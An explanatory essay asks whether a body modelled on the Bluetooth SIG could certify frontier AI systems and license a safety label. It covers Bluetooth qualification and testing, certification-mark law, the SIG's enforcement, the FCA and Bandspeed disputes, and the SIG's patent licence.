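# Could a body like the Bluetooth SIG certify AI systems before they carry a safety label?

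## How Bluetooth qualification works, and the proposal to copy it for AI

Bluetooth is a standard for short-range radio links between devices such as phones, headphones and computers. Many thousands of companies make Bluetooth products. They shipped more than 5.4 billion devices in 2025, according to ABI Research's *Bluetooth Device Shipments by Application* (2026). A non-profit membership body, the Bluetooth Special Interest Group (SIG), writes the specifications and owns the name and logo. Before a manufacturer may use the name on a product, the product must complete the SIG's qualification process, which combines declarations by the manufacturer, any required testing, a payment and a review.

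A similar body for artificial intelligence would own a safety label and let companies put it only on frontier AI systems that had passed its tests. A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, together with the software, instructions and tools through which a company offers it. Whether this could work depends on what the SIG does, which is less than most people would guess from the logo on a box. Many Bluetooth products reach the shops without any new Bluetooth test, and the SIG's reviewers work mainly from documents that manufacturers send them.

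### The SIG and its two licences

Ericsson, IBM, Intel, Nokia and Toshiba announced Bluetooth on 20 May 1998. According to Intel's *Telecommunications And PC Technology Leaders Join To Deliver Enhanced Wireless Communications Solutions* (1998), Ericsson supplied the basic radio expertise, Nokia added radio and handset software, Intel brought chips and software, and IBM and Toshiba worked on a common specification for building the technology into mobile devices. The five wanted to replace the cables, often different for every brand, that business travellers carried. A replacement would be of little use unless one company's phone could connect to another company's laptop, so the founders needed other firms to build to the same specification, and they offered the core technology free of royalties. Intel dated the group's formation to early 1998, but Bluetooth SIG's *20 years of blue* dates it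 to the day of the announcement and gives standardisation and interoperability (products from different makers working together) as the reason for founding it.

The Bluetooth SIG has since taken on several jobs that other industries split among separate bodies. It describes itself as a standards developer, a product certification body, an administrator of patents and trademarks, and a trade association. It counts more than 40,000 companies in its patent arrangement, and more than 70,000 new products completed qualification in 2022.

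According to Bluetooth SIG's *Governing documents*, a company that joins the SIG signs a general membership agreement and two licences. Under the trademark licence, the SIG lets the member use the Bluetooth name and logo. Under the patent and copyright licence, members let one another use their "necessary claims", which are the patent claims that any implementation of the specification would infringe.

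Both licences depend on qualification. Bluetooth SIG's *Bluetooth Trademark License Agreement* (2022) defines "Bluetooth Products" as products that comply with the specifications and have passed the qualification process, and members may put the name only on goods and related services that meet the agreement's terms. Bluetooth SIG's *Bluetooth Patent/Copyright License Agreement* (2016) gives permission only for the "Compliant Portion" of a product, and a portion counts as compliant only if, among other conditions, it has gone through qualification.

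A company that skips qualification loses both the right to use the Bluetooth name and the patent licence. A company that sells Bluetooth-enabled goods as its own must comply with the patent licence even if it doesn't use the trademarks, according to Bluetooth SIG's *Do I need to be a member*, and only members receive that licence. This arrangement dates from Bluetooth's early years. O'Reilly's *Qualification and Type Approval*, a chapter of an early Bluetooth book, describes the founding companies, Ericsson in particular, as licensing their key patents free to manufacturers whose products passed.

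### From a product name to a public listing

Bluetooth SIG's *Qualification Program Reference Document* (fourth version, July 2025) sets out the rules for the process. A member completes five phases in an online tool: entering product details, specifying the Design, paying a fee, submitting its documents and waiting for the SIG to verify them.

The product details are a name, a description, a model number and a publication date. The name and model number must match the ones the company will use to sell the product. The publication date can be up to 180 days after submission, so a company can qualify a product before announcing it.

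The SIG's rules define a Design as an implementation of one or more Bluetooth specifications. In practice, it is the radio hardware and software that provide Bluetooth in a product. Several products may share one Design, and the SIG gives each Design a reference number. A member can use a single existing Design unchanged, combine existing Designs in one of a few permitted ways, or create a new one.

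For a new Design, the member fills in a form marking which features the Design contains. The form is based on the Implementation Conformance Statement, a list of all the features in a specification, which the SIG publishes for each one. The marked features are the manufacturer's own claims about what it has built, and every later step starts from them.

Software then checks the form for consistency. Bluetooth specifications divide the work into layers, from the radio at the bottom to functions such as audio at the top. A layer is complete only if it includes all the mandatory features and all the mandatory elements of any optional feature the maker adds. The software checks for at least one complete layer, for dependencies between features in different layers, and for an acceptable overall configuration. If a maker claims an optional feature but leaves out one of its mandatory elements, the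 form fails. Because the software doesn't test the device, it can't detect a false claim that is consistent with the rest of the form.

If the form calls for testing, the tool generates a test plan from it. The plan consists mostly of conformance tests, which check whether a product meets a written specification. Products that meet the same specification should work together, but InformIT's *Bluetooth Qualification Program Overview* notes that they do not always do so. The plan therefore sometimes also includes interoperability tests, for example when a member adds a new function on top of the core specification.

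The SIG sorts the tests into categories that determine who may run each test and on what equipment. "Validated" equipment has been through the SIG's own approval procedure for test systems.

| Tests | Who may run them | Equipment | Evidence for the SIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category A, radio and link layers (mandatory) | A laboratory that the SIG recognises, which may be the member's own | Validated only | Declaration and report |
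| Category A, other layers (mandatory) | The member, a recognised laboratory or another third party | Validated only | Declaration and report |
| Category B (mandatory) | The member, a recognised laboratory or another third party | Validated, or the member's own set-up | Declaration and report |
| Category C (optional, recommended) | The member, a recognised laboratory or another third party | Validated, or the member's own set-up | Declaration only |
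| Categories D and X (optional) | The member, a recognised laboratory or another third party | Validated, or the member's own set-up | Declaration if the member runs them |

The member must pass every test it runs, except a few for which the rules accept an inconclusive result. If the product fails a test, the member can change it and test again, or apply for a waiver. The SIG grants waivers for its own faults, such as an error in a test procedure or the test equipment, and for tests that no commercially available equipment can perform. A waiver applies to every member affected by the same error.

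After paying a fee that varies with membership level, the member uploads its form, its test reports and a test declaration. The declaration is the test plan with a verdict and a date filled in for each test. The possible verdicts are pass, inconclusive, waived and not required. There is no verdict for failure because a company must resolve any failures before it submits. The member also attests that its information is accurate and complete. It must keep the detailed test logs for at least a year after it stops selling the product and show them to the SIG on request.

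Bluetooth SIG staff then review the submission. They typically check that the test reports are valid, that an approved waiver covers any inconsistency in the form, and that the product has the configuration its maker claims. The SIG approves most submissions within one business day and aims to finish more complex ones within five. If it rejects a submission, it explains why, and the company can correct the fault and resubmit, or appeal in writing within 30 days.

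An approved product goes into a database that anyone can search. Customs officials, distributors and online retailers use it, according to Bluetooth SIG's *Protecting all members by ensuring Bluetooth enabled products are properly qualified*. The public can see the company, product name, model number, description and a link to the product's website. Only members can see the Design number and the form with the claimed features. A shopper can confirm that a pair of headphones has qualified, but can't tell from the listing exactly what it qualified for.

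### A chip maker and an earbud brand

Suppose a company has designed a new Bluetooth chip and written the software that runs on it. It has no earlier Design to build on, so it fills in the form from scratch and receives a long test plan. The company must use a laboratory that the SIG recognises for the tests of the transmitter and receiver, and for the tests of the link layers, which control how two devices set up and keep a connection.

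A Bluetooth Qualification Test Facility offers its services to any member, while a Bluetooth Recognized Test Facility belongs to a member and may test only that member's products. The Reference Document describes both as accredited, but Bluetooth SIG's *Qualification test facilities program overview* requires accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, only for the facilities that serve all members. The SIG recognises each laboratory of either type only for the tests it has shown it can perform, and the recognition lapses after 12 months unless the SIG renews it.

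The 2026 list in Bluetooth SIG's *Qualification test facilities* contains 50 open laboratories and 13 in-house ones at companies such as Qualcomm, Broadcom, Intel, Samsung and Meta. Nearly all the open laboratories concentrate on the radio or on the upper layers. Most of the laboratories allowed to run link-layer tests are in-house, with ten of the 13 in-house laboratories allowed to do so, compared with seven of the 50 open ones. These figures don't measure how many tests each laboratory performs. A chip maker can need both kinds of laboratory. Nordic Semiconductor's in-house laboratory in Oslo, for example, is allowed to run link-layer tests but not radio tests, so under the rules an open laboratory would have to run the radio tests for a new Nordic chip.

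The chip maker's engineers can run the mandatory tests for the layers above in-house. When the SIG approves the submission, the Design receives its number, and the chip maker can let other members build products on it.

An earbud brand now buys that chip, with its software, and puts it in its own casing. The chip maker cannot qualify the earbuds for the brand, because Bluetooth SIG requires each company to qualify its own products under its own membership account (*Bluetooth Qualification Process overview*). The brand only has to enter the earbuds' name and model number and the chip maker's Design number, sign the declarations, and pay a fee if this is its first product with that Design. It doesn't fill in a feature form or run any Bluetooth tests. The process can take as little as ten minutes, according to Bluetooth SIG's *Quick start guide* (2025).

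The SIG can still turn the brand down, for instance if the number belongs to a Design that lacks something an audio product needs. The brand itself judges whether the casing and the other parts around the chip affect compliance.

Chip makers encourage customers to take this route. Nordic Semiconductor's *Bluetooth qualification* warns that the full process can be complex and time-consuming, and recommends that customers inherit Nordic's qualifications. A customer that wants functions Nordic has not qualified must build them and run the tests for them.

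Both cases show how much the system relies on its members. The chip maker states what it has built, runs many of the tests itself, and may own the laboratory that runs the rest. The earbud brand declares that it has used the Design unchanged. The SIG writes the rules, supplies the software, recognises the laboratories and reads the paperwork, but the process does not require its staff to examine the product itself. This is probably enough for wireless headphones. Owners notice on the first day if a pair will not connect and return it to the shop, and rival manufacturers can buy a pair and test it themselves.

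### The argument for copying it

The two Bluetooth companies have close counterparts in AI. A developer is a company that trains an AI model, and a deployer is one that builds a product or service on it. A firm that sells a customer-service assistant built on another company's model is a deployer, just as the earbud brand builds on another company's chip. If AI copied the Bluetooth arrangement, the developer would put its system through the full set of tests once, and deployers that used the system unchanged would then register their own products quickly and cheaply. A certifying body, the counterpart of the SIG, would own the safety label and decide who may use it.

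Several related schemes are under discussion, most of them based on something other than Bluetooth qualification. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan a body to test advanced models before deployment. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), citing CNN, traces the talks to a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

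Other schemes give the state a larger part. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies to certify developers, who would take part voluntarily and receive legal protection in return. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. According to Pluribus News' *California nonprofit pushes voluntary AI safety certification legislation*, the nonprofit Fathom has promoted voluntary safety certification for AI, modeled on the American product tester Underwriters Laboratories, and legislators in at least four states have introduced bills for such certification. Wang cites the SIG itself as a precedent in a proposal for robots, *AI Robot Mark Certification Model*.

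The Bluetooth version for frontier AI is best read as a design to examine, and not as any of these groups' plan. It joins a protected label to shared patents and puts both under the control of the companies that need them. Written out as an argument, the case for it has seven premises:

1. The label is worth having. Customers, insurers or governments would treat a labelled AI system better than an unlabelled one.
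2. Its owner can withhold it. The certifying body has the legal means to keep the label off systems that have not qualified, and to take it away later.
3. A further benefit draws companies in. Bluetooth manufacturers need the patent licence even if they care nothing for the name, and AI developers would need some comparable reason to join.
4. Those who set the tests can be trusted. Companies that must pass the tests do not bend them in their own favour.
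5. There is a standard to pass. Somebody can write down what a safe AI system does, precisely enough for a tester to say whether a given system does it.
6. The certified thing stays the same. The system that people use next month is still, in every way that matters for safety, the one that the laboratory tested.
7. Test results predict behaviour in use, including in novel settings, that is, situations that differ from those the tests contained.

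If all seven hold, a body like the SIG could certify AI systems, and the label would tell people something true about safety.

There is decent evidence from other industries that a label can be worth having. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the Underwriters Laboratories mark appears on 22 billion products a year, and under European product rules, retailers ask for the right documents and insurers set prices partly on evidence of conformity. For AI, *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) predicts that certified systems will gain easier access to foreign markets, spare their makers repeated compliance work in different countries, and reduce the risk of liability. It also suggests that governments should favour certified systems when buying AI, which would create demand before consumers had learned to look for a label. These gains are still mostly forecasts, and they depend on the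 other premises, since an insurer has no reason to lower a premium for a label that provides little information about the risk.

The following sections examine the premises, beginning with the owner's power to withhold the label. The consequences depend on which premise is false. If developers see no reason to join, the scheme stays small and buyers are about where they were before. It is more dangerous if developers can earn the label by passing tests that are a poor guide to real use, because people may then rely on an AI system where they would otherwise have checked its work.

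## What a certification mark lets its owner control

The second premise is that a certifying body can withhold its label from AI systems that have not qualified and revoke it after granting it. The SIG can do both with the Bluetooth name because it owns the name and courts enforce that ownership. Trademark law covers a word or logo and the claims companies make with it, but not the product itself, so an AI developer that lost a safety label could keep offering the same system without it.

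### Trademarks, certification marks, collective marks and CE

A trademark shows buyers where a product comes from, while a certification mark shows that the product has some quality they could not easily check themselves, regardless of who made it. Contreras (2018), in *Trademarks, Certification Marks and Technical Standards*, gives the example of LEED, an environmental mark for buildings. The U.S. Green Building Council owns the mark and runs the rating system, and other companies construct the buildings. A collective mark shows that its user belongs to a group, as "Realtor" does for members of the National Association of Realtors.

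Unlike a private label, the CE mark is required by European law on many kinds of product, including toys and phone chargers. By adding it, the manufacturer declares that the product meets the relevant European rules. A company that gives up a private label may lose customers, but without a required CE mark it cannot legally sell the product in the European Union. The EU's AI Act provides for CE marking of the AI systems it classes as high-risk.

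The safety label would be a certification mark, as "Bluetooth" is in the United States. The certifying body would have to choose the label's name carefully, because American law doesn't protect generic terms and protects merely descriptive ones only once the public links them with a particular source. Contreras rates "Bluetooth" as a strong mark because the name of a Viking king has no obvious connection with radio. The certifying body would probably struggle to register "Safe AI", which just describes the product, and any developer could still call its own system safe.

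Protection also varies by country, which matters for systems that people can use from anywhere. When Contreras wrote, the United States, Britain, China and India registered certification marks, and the European Union had done so since October 2017. France and Germany treated them as collective marks, and Japan had no procedure for registering them. The SIG has applied to register its marks in more than 120 countries and territories.

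### What American law asks of the owner

In the United States, the owner of a certification mark must control how others use it, may not put it on its own goods, and must let anyone who meets the standard use it. An owner that breaks these rules can lose the mark.

Because a certification mark's owner may not put it on its own goods, an AI developer could not own the safety label and also use it on its models. Several developers would have to set up a separate body that sells no AI, much as Ericsson, Intel and the others set up the SIG. The SIG has worked this way for more than two decades, so the arrangement would probably satisfy the rule for AI too. The separation between owner and sellers would be only formal, since the companies that founded the body could still choose its directors.

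A members-only label is in tension with the duty to admit anyone who meets the standard. Contreras thinks the SIG reduces the problem by charging nothing for basic membership. He warns that a body may risk cancellation of its mark if it charges more than a nominal fee to join or excessive fees for testing and certification. According to Bluetooth SIG's *Dues and fees* (2026), basic membership is still free, and a basic member pays $12,000 the first time it qualifies a product with a given Design. The Wi-Fi Alliance, which certifies Wi-Fi products, charged most members $5,000 a year in 2018.

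Testing a frontier AI system could cost far more than testing a radio chip. A small developer might build a system that meets the standard but be unable to pay for the testing. The certifying body could lower that risk by basing its fees on a developer's revenue, or by letting non-members apply on the same terms as members.

The duty to admit would also stop the founders from shutting out competitors that met the standard. If three American developers founded the body, it could not turn away a qualifying Chinese rival or a qualifying company that publishes its models for anyone to download. But the rule governs how the owner applies its standard, and the owner still has considerable freedom to decide what the standard requires. If the standard required a developer to be able to cut off any user who misuses the system, no downloadable model could pass, and the body could exclude all of them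 without refusing an applicant that complied. Whether such a requirement protected the public or the founders would be a question for antitrust law more than for trademark law.

### Who checks the product

Standards bodies distinguish three kinds of certification by who certifies the product. In first-party certification, the manufacturer declares that its own product meets the standard. This is cheap and quick, but the manufacturer has an obvious conflict of interest. In second-party certification, the body that wrote the standard certifies the product. Contreras regards this as more reliable but still somewhat suspect, because the body wants many products certified to its standard. In third-party certification, an organisation independent of both the manufacturer and the standards body certifies the product. Even then, he notes, the certifier may face commercial pressure to pass as many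 products as possible.

Bluetooth combines self-certification, outside testing and review by the mark's owner. An earbud brand certifies itself when it declares that it has used a chip maker's Design unchanged, and a chip maker that tests in its own laboratory is also largely certifying itself. An open laboratory adds an outside check on the radio. The SIG's staff then review the paperwork against the SIG's specifications.

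Wi-Fi relies more on outsiders than Bluetooth does. An engineering association, the IEEE, writes the underlying standard, and the separate Wi-Fi Alliance certifies products against it. In 2018 the Alliance used 12 independent laboratories and counted more than 40,000 certified products. It also gave away test software that any manufacturer could run, but to earn certification a manufacturer had to join the Alliance and send the product to one of the laboratories. Certified products may carry the "Wi-Fi Certified" logo. The Alliance has also registered the word "Wi-Fi", but according to Contreras it neither authorises nor restricts the use of that word alone, which may have become generic.

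The owners of the USB standard gave up control of the name. The USB Implementers Forum owns the mark "Certified USB" but has never registered "USB" alone. In 2008 it successfully opposed another company's attempt to register "USB-House", arguing that "USB" is a generic term for a kind of computer port. Any manufacturer can therefore write "USB" on a box, and buyers can tell that the Forum was involved only from the word "Certified".

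Contreras concludes that some standards bodies protect their names too aggressively. He argues that shoppers mainly use a name like Bluetooth to learn what a device can do, and that a manufacturer should be able to state this truthfully with few formalities. His argument is persuasive for a radio feature but much weaker for a safety label, because a false claim of safety may go unnoticed until someone is hurt. On this point, an AI certifying body would do better to follow the SIG, which licenses its name and logo only to members and lets them put either on a product only if it has qualified.

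### What the SIG promises, and what it doesn't

The Bluetooth SIG's trademark licence gives it wide powers over its members. A member must keep its Bluetooth products at or above the industry's usual level of quality at all times, and the SIG or its agents may inspect products that are on sale. The member also agrees not to challenge the SIG's ownership of the marks. The member may not use the marks in connection with "excessively hazardous activities", or suggest that the SIG supplies the product.

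The SIG takes on very little responsibility in return. Neither the licence nor any approval by the SIG counts as a statement about the supply or use of a product, and the SIG disclaims all warranties. If a customer sues the SIG because a member's product caused harm or did not match the specification, the member must bear the cost to the extent that the claim arises directly from the member's use of the marks on its products.

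These terms suit a body that certifies radio links. The SIG cannot know whether a pair of headphones will overheat, and few people would read the Bluetooth logo as a promise that they won't. But people would probably read a safety label on an AI system as a promise that the system is safe. If the certifying body copied the SIG's terms, it would present systems to the public as safe while denying in its contracts that its approval meant anything about their use.

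An AI certification body could close the gap by narrowing the label's claim, for example to the name and date of the tests that the system passed. Or it could keep the broader claim and accept some liability when a certified system caused harm. Liability would give it a strong reason to test carefully, but it would need more insurance or reserves than a non-profit like the SIG does. One advantage of the SIG's indemnity for AI is that it leaves the cost of a harmful product with the company that made it, but the certifier then has less to lose from passing the product.

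### How the SIG enforces its rules

Qualification is mostly a review of documents, but the SIG does test some products after they reach the market. Bluetooth SIG's *Trademark License Enforcement Program* (2024) provides for three kinds of audit:

- In a compliance folder audit, staff check the documents behind a qualification, sometimes at the member's premises.
- In a qualified product audit, they check at random whether a listed product met the requirements of the process. The member gets at least 30 days' notice.
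- In a product compliance audit, they typically test the product, including whether it works with other products, and may send it to a laboratory if they find a problem. They can do this without notice.

The SIG also looks for products that were never qualified. According to Bluetooth SIG's *Brand enforcement program*, staff watch online marketplaces and company websites, and members report one another's products. If a seller neither qualifies a product nor removes the listing, the SIG acts to have the marketplace remove it. Customs officers who cannot find a product in the public database may hold the shipment, and may destroy it if the SIG does not confirm that the product is authorised.

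A timetable starts when staff record a violation by a member. The charges below, which the SIG calls cost recovery fees, took effect on 1 March 2026. The column with higher charges applies to a member that has failed an audit in the past 36 months.

| Time since the first notice | What the SIG does | First failure | Each further failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to day 45 | Sends reminders on days 15 and 30 | $0 | $2,500 |
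| Day 46 to suspension | Sends further notices; on day 75, reports the member to the board for a vote on suspension | $6,000 | $8,500 |
| After suspension | Shuts the member out until it has fixed the fault and paid | $12,000 | $14,500 |

To settle the matter, the member proposes a corrective action plan, which the staff can accept or send back. The plan might require the member to supply missing documents, repeat tests or change the product, normally within 90 days of the staff's approval. A member that does not carry out its plan can face a vote on suspension no later than 165 days after the first notice. The board can depart from this timetable.

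Suspension takes effect immediately unless the board decides otherwise, and it covers the member's affiliated companies. The SIG removes the member from its directory, ends the member's access to the qualification tools and bars the member's staff from working groups. It deletes the member's qualifications that break the rules from the public database, and it may warn retailers about products that never qualified.

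An AI certifying body could adopt the random audits with few changes. It could go further than the SIG by testing hosted AI systems through ordinary customer accounts, so that developers wouldn't know who the testers were. The deadlines and charges would need rethinking. A delay of five and a half months is tolerable when a speaker lacks a test report, but a frontier AI system with a dangerous flaw could reach a great many people in that time, and its developer might already have replaced it with a newer one. A charge of $12,000 would be too small to deter a company that spends billions on training.

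The SIG's trademark licence has a faster route, which lets the SIG order a member to stop using a mark if a third party merely alleges that the use is misleading or deceptive. The SIG must give the member details and a reasonable time to comply. A safety body could adapt this into a temporary suspension while it investigates. It would need a safeguard against companies that make allegations to damage a competitor, such as requiring its own testers to reproduce the fault first.

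### A carmaker that didn't join

The enforcement programme works through membership. The SIG has to rely on trademark law against a company that has signed no agreement with it, and its dispute with the carmaker FCA US tested the limits of that law.

FCA makes cars under the Fiat, Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram brands. According to the opinion in *Bluetooth SIG Inc. v. FCA US LLC* (FindLaw), FCA bought Bluetooth-equipped head units (the radio and screen in the dashboard) from suppliers that had qualified them. It used the Bluetooth marks on the units and in its publications, but did not take the further steps the SIG required for the cars themselves. FCA was in the same position as the earbud brand, except that it skipped the declaration and the payment.

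The SIG sued FCA in 2018, arguing that a carmaker does more than resell a component. Schwimmer Legal's *Interesting lawsuit* (2018) summarizes the SIG's reasoning that building the unit into the car's system may alter it. FCA answered that its suppliers had already qualified the units and paid the fees. According to the trial court's 2020 ruling (vLex, *Bluetooth Sig, Inc. v. FCA US LLC*), FCA complained that qualifying them again would mean several fees for the same unit.

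FCA's main defence was the first-sale doctrine, under which a trademark owner that has authorised the sale of an item generally cannot use the trademark to control its resale. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington rejected the defence in 2020. In *Bluetooth SIG, Inc. v. FCA US, LLC*, an order of May 2021, the court repeated its reasoning that the SIG does not produce head units, and that FCA does not resell them because it installs them in cars and sells the cars. But the judge accepted that others might reasonably disagree, and allowed FCA to take the question to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

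In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that the first-sale doctrine can apply when a company builds a trademarked product into a new one. It relied on the Supreme Court's 1924 decision in *Prestonettes v. Coty*. Prestonettes bought Coty's face powder, added a binder, pressed it into compacts and sold them. The Supreme Court allowed Prestonettes to name Coty's powder as an ingredient, provided it told the public that it had pressed the powder itself, so customers would know who was responsible if a compact crumbled.

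The protection therefore depends on disclosure. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether FCA had disclosed enough about its relationship with Bluetooth, and sent that question back to the trial court. The circuit's model jury instruction, *15.27 Defenses—First Sale*, now gives the Bluetooth case as an example and limits the defence to sellers who disclose adequately.

FCA had also challenged the mark itself. It produced a survey in which 82% of respondents took "Bluetooth" for a generic term, according to Norwood-Kelly and Esquenet (2020), two lawyers who summarised the 2020 ruling. If a court agreed that the word was generic, the SIG could no longer reserve it for qualified products. FCA also argued that the SIG had abandoned its marks in the car industry through "naked licensing", which means letting others use a mark without controlling the quality of their goods. The SIG's quality-control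 records had gaps of several years. The trial court said that "perfection, or even proficiency, is not the standard", but the Ninth Circuit noted that genericness and naked licensing could both still go to trial.

No court resolved them. Bloomberg Law's *Bluetooth, Fiat-Chrysler Settle Trademark Suit Ahead of Trial* (2023) reported a settlement less than two weeks before the 13 March trial date, with no details available. The docket in Patexia's *Bluetooth SIG, Inc. v. FCA US, LLC* shows that the judge permanently dismissed all claims the next day and left each side to pay its own costs.

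The case shows that a certifying body cannot count on trademark law to make every company that builds on a certified product apply and pay. It also shows that the body has a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to audit regularly and keep the records, because an owner that stops checking gives its opponents an argument for taking the mark away.

### A deployer that advertises the label

A deployer would be in a position like FCA's if it built a customer-service assistant on a certified model, left the model unchanged, and put the safety label on its website without applying to the certifying body. This would violate rules like the SIG's. In a notice to members, Bluetooth SIG tells each company to qualify every product bearing its marks that the company "builds, brands, or otherwise represents as its own".

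It is unclear whether the deployer could defend itself as FCA did. The first-sale doctrine depends on an authorised sale of an item, and most deployers never buy one. They use a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers, and pay for each request they send to it. A court could well treat this as a service, which would leave no first sale to rely on. A deployer that downloads a model holds a copy, but usually under a licence and often for free, so it may not have bought anything either. The FCA case concerned physical head units, so the courts had no occasion to consider this.

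The deployer would have a second defence in nominative fair use, which lets a company use someone else's mark to refer truthfully to their product. Contreras describes how the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, applied it to a certification mark in 2016. A training company had called one of its instructors a "Master CISSP", using the name of an information security certificate that another organisation awards. The court added three questions to the usual test for confusion: whether the company needed the mark to describe the service, whether it used more of the mark than it needed, and whether it did anything to suggest the mark owner's endorsement. Other appeals courts use different tests.

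On those questions, a deployer could probably lawfully state in a plain sentence which model it uses and that the certifying body has certified that model. It probably could not lawfully put the label's logo at the top of its home page, because visitors would take the logo as an endorsement of the whole assistant. The certifying body might as well accept the plain sentence and prescribe its wording. It could require deployers to add that the body has tested the model as the developer supplies it but has not tested the assistant.

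Such a notice may satisfy a court but do little for the user. The reasoning in *Prestonettes* depends on customers noticing when a product gets worse and being able to tell who made it worse. Anyone can see that a powder compact has crumbled, but someone who gets bad medical advice from an assistant may never learn that it was bad. If they do, they can't tell whether the certified model or the deployer's instructions caused it.

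The certifying body could get more control from contracts than from trademark law. The SIG had no agreement with FCA, but a deployer of a hosted model has to accept terms of service to get access. The certifying body could make developers write the label's rules into those terms, just as the SIG already makes its members bind the affiliates and contractors that use its marks. A deployer that misused the label would then risk losing access to the model, a far more serious threat than a trademark suit. The weakness is that the developer would have to cut off its own paying customer.

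### Taking the label away

When the SIG orders a member to stop using a mark, the member must remove the mark from the products and packaging it still holds, or destroy them if removal is impossible. Headphones already sold stay in use with the logo on them, which hardly matters for a radio feature.

With a hosted model, withdrawal could work much better than it does for Bluetooth. The label would appear on a screen, so the certifying body could supply it as a link to a live entry in its database. If the body withdrew the certificate, the label would change for every user at once, including people using other companies' products that displayed it through the same link. Because all requests go to the developer's computers, the developer could also repair, restrict or switch off the model for everyone. But losing a trademark licence would not oblige it to do any of these things, and users who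 never looked at the label would carry on as before.

The certifying body might also hesitate to act against a widely used model. Many Bluetooth products can share one chip maker's Design, and thousands of assistants might similarly be built on one certified model. If the body withdrew that model's certification, all of them would lose the label, and their makers, who had done nothing wrong, would press the body to wait. The body could set out in advance which findings lead to immediate withdrawal, and give deployers a fixed period to move to another certified model when the fault is less urgent.

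Withdrawing a certificate would achieve much less against a downloadable model. Anyone who has a copy of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, can run it without the developer's help. The certifying body could make the developer drop the label from its own pages, and could ask the websites that distribute models to do the same, as the SIG does with online marketplaces. But it could not recall the copies, and it would have no agreement with most of the people who hold them. A company that kept using a copy could truthfully write that the model was certified on a certain date, and would have little reason to mention that the certificate had since been withdrawn. The body could limit the damage by giving every certificate an expiry date and requiring the date to appear wherever the label does.

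If the label were withdrawn from either kind of model, the developer would lose only the benefits of having the label. A Bluetooth manufacturer would also lose the patent licence for its product.

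## The patent licence and what could replace it for AI

The patent licence gives manufacturers a reason to qualify their products even if they don't need the Bluetooth name. A similar licence probably wouldn't attract AI developers, because the best-known developers own few patents, and none on safety that others clearly need.

### What members license to one another

The patent licence that the Bluetooth SIG publishes is a contract among its members. Each new member grants a licence to all the others and receives one from them. The SIG signs on behalf of the companies that direct it, but grants no patent rights of its own.

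A patent ends in a list of claims, each defining something the owner can stop others from doing. Members license only their necessary claims, and a claim counts as necessary only if there is no technically reasonable way to avoid infringing it. If there are two good ways to build a feature and a claim covers only one, that claim is not necessary and its owner can still charge for it. The licence also excludes any claim that would require the member to pay royalties to an outsider.

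A clause called "Scope" further limits the licence to the protocols and data formats that devices need to work together, and the electrical signals that the specification describes in detail for that purpose. It excludes chip manufacturing, operating systems, applications and user interfaces. A company with a valuable patent on noise cancellation can therefore join without having to license that patent.

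The licence applies only to the "Compliant Portion" of a product. This part must complete qualification, follow the specification, fall within the Scope and meet the SIG's compliance requirements. Suppose a company sells "wireless earbuds" with no Bluetooth name or logo on the box, and their radio follows the specification but was never qualified. The company has not misused a trademark, but it has no patent licence for the earbuds, so any member with a necessary claim could sue.

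Within these limits the licence is free, worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable. The SIG can withdraw permission to use its name, but it cannot revoke patent rights that members have granted one another. A member that lost only the right to use the name would keep its patent licence for products that were still qualified. The SIG's control over the licence comes from deciding which products count as qualified. If it deletes a product's qualification, the licence no longer covers that product.

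Another clause discourages lawsuits over patents outside the licence. If a member with no necessary claims sues a headphone maker over noise cancellation, and the headphone maker owns necessary claims, the headphone maker may start charging that member a reasonable royalty for them, backdated to the alleged start of the infringement. The clause does not apply if the suit is defensive or if the member suing owns necessary claims.

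A member that leaves the SIG remains bound by the licences it gave, and keeps those it received, for every specification adopted before it left. It does not have to license its patents for later specifications, except for material it contributed and, in certain cases, parts carried over from earlier ones. A member that objects to a new specification has three weeks after notice of its adoption to withdraw and avoid licensing its patents for it. These rules prevent a company from joining, waiting until the industry depends on its patents, and then leaving to sue.

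### Bandspeed and the limits of the licence

Because the licence binds only members, a qualified product can still infringe an outsider's patent. Bandspeed owns patents on adaptive frequency hopping, in which a radio jumps between channels, avoiding those with interference. It wrote to SIG members alleging that products infringe if they use version 2.0+EDR or later of the core specification, or the low-energy protocol in version 4.0 or later. According to Bluetooth SIG's *Patent Infringement Litigation Initiated by Bandspeed LLC*, the SIG has no licence to these patents, cannot grant one, and does not buy licences on its members' behalf.

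Companies also disputed whether Bandspeed was an outsider to the SIG. It joined in September 2001 and, by its own account, left in December 2002, before the SIG adopted the versions named in Bandspeed's letters. Toshiba and other companies argued in court that Bandspeed had licensed its technology to every member by contributing it to the SIG, but Bandspeed denied this.

Qualification did not spare manufacturers the expense of the dispute. Logitech settled Bandspeed's claims over its Bluetooth speakers in January 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Logitech Settles Bluetooth Speaker Patent Infringement Lawsuit* (2024). In November 2024, the US patent office gave notice that it would cancel all the claims of a patent Bandspeed had asserted in more than 20 lawsuits since 2014, according to Unified Patents' *Bandspeed Bluetooth patent held invalid* (2024). A licence among members covers only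 the patents that members hold, so an AI certifying body could not protect its members from outsiders' patent claims either.

### Why manufacturers join, and why AI developers might not

Manufacturers want the licence because they cannot build to the Bluetooth specification without using members' patents, and because a device that does not meet the specification cannot connect to the billions that do.

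Companies have less reason to qualify for the patent licence as the patents expire. In Nicholas's thread *Bluetooth SIG Fees* on Nordic Semiconductor's developer forum, a user points out that patents on the original low-energy features should run out within a few years. A company that avoided both the Bluetooth name and every unexpired patent would then not need to qualify. The SIG can keep the licence valuable by adding new features that manufacturers want.

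AI developers depend less on one another's patents. According to figures from the patent analysts IFI Claims, reported in Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026), Google filed 671 American AI patent applications in 2025 and Microsoft filed 585, while OpenAI filed 27, Anthropic seven, and DeepSeek and xAI none. Apart from Google, the developers best known for frontier models would have few patents to contribute to a shared pool.

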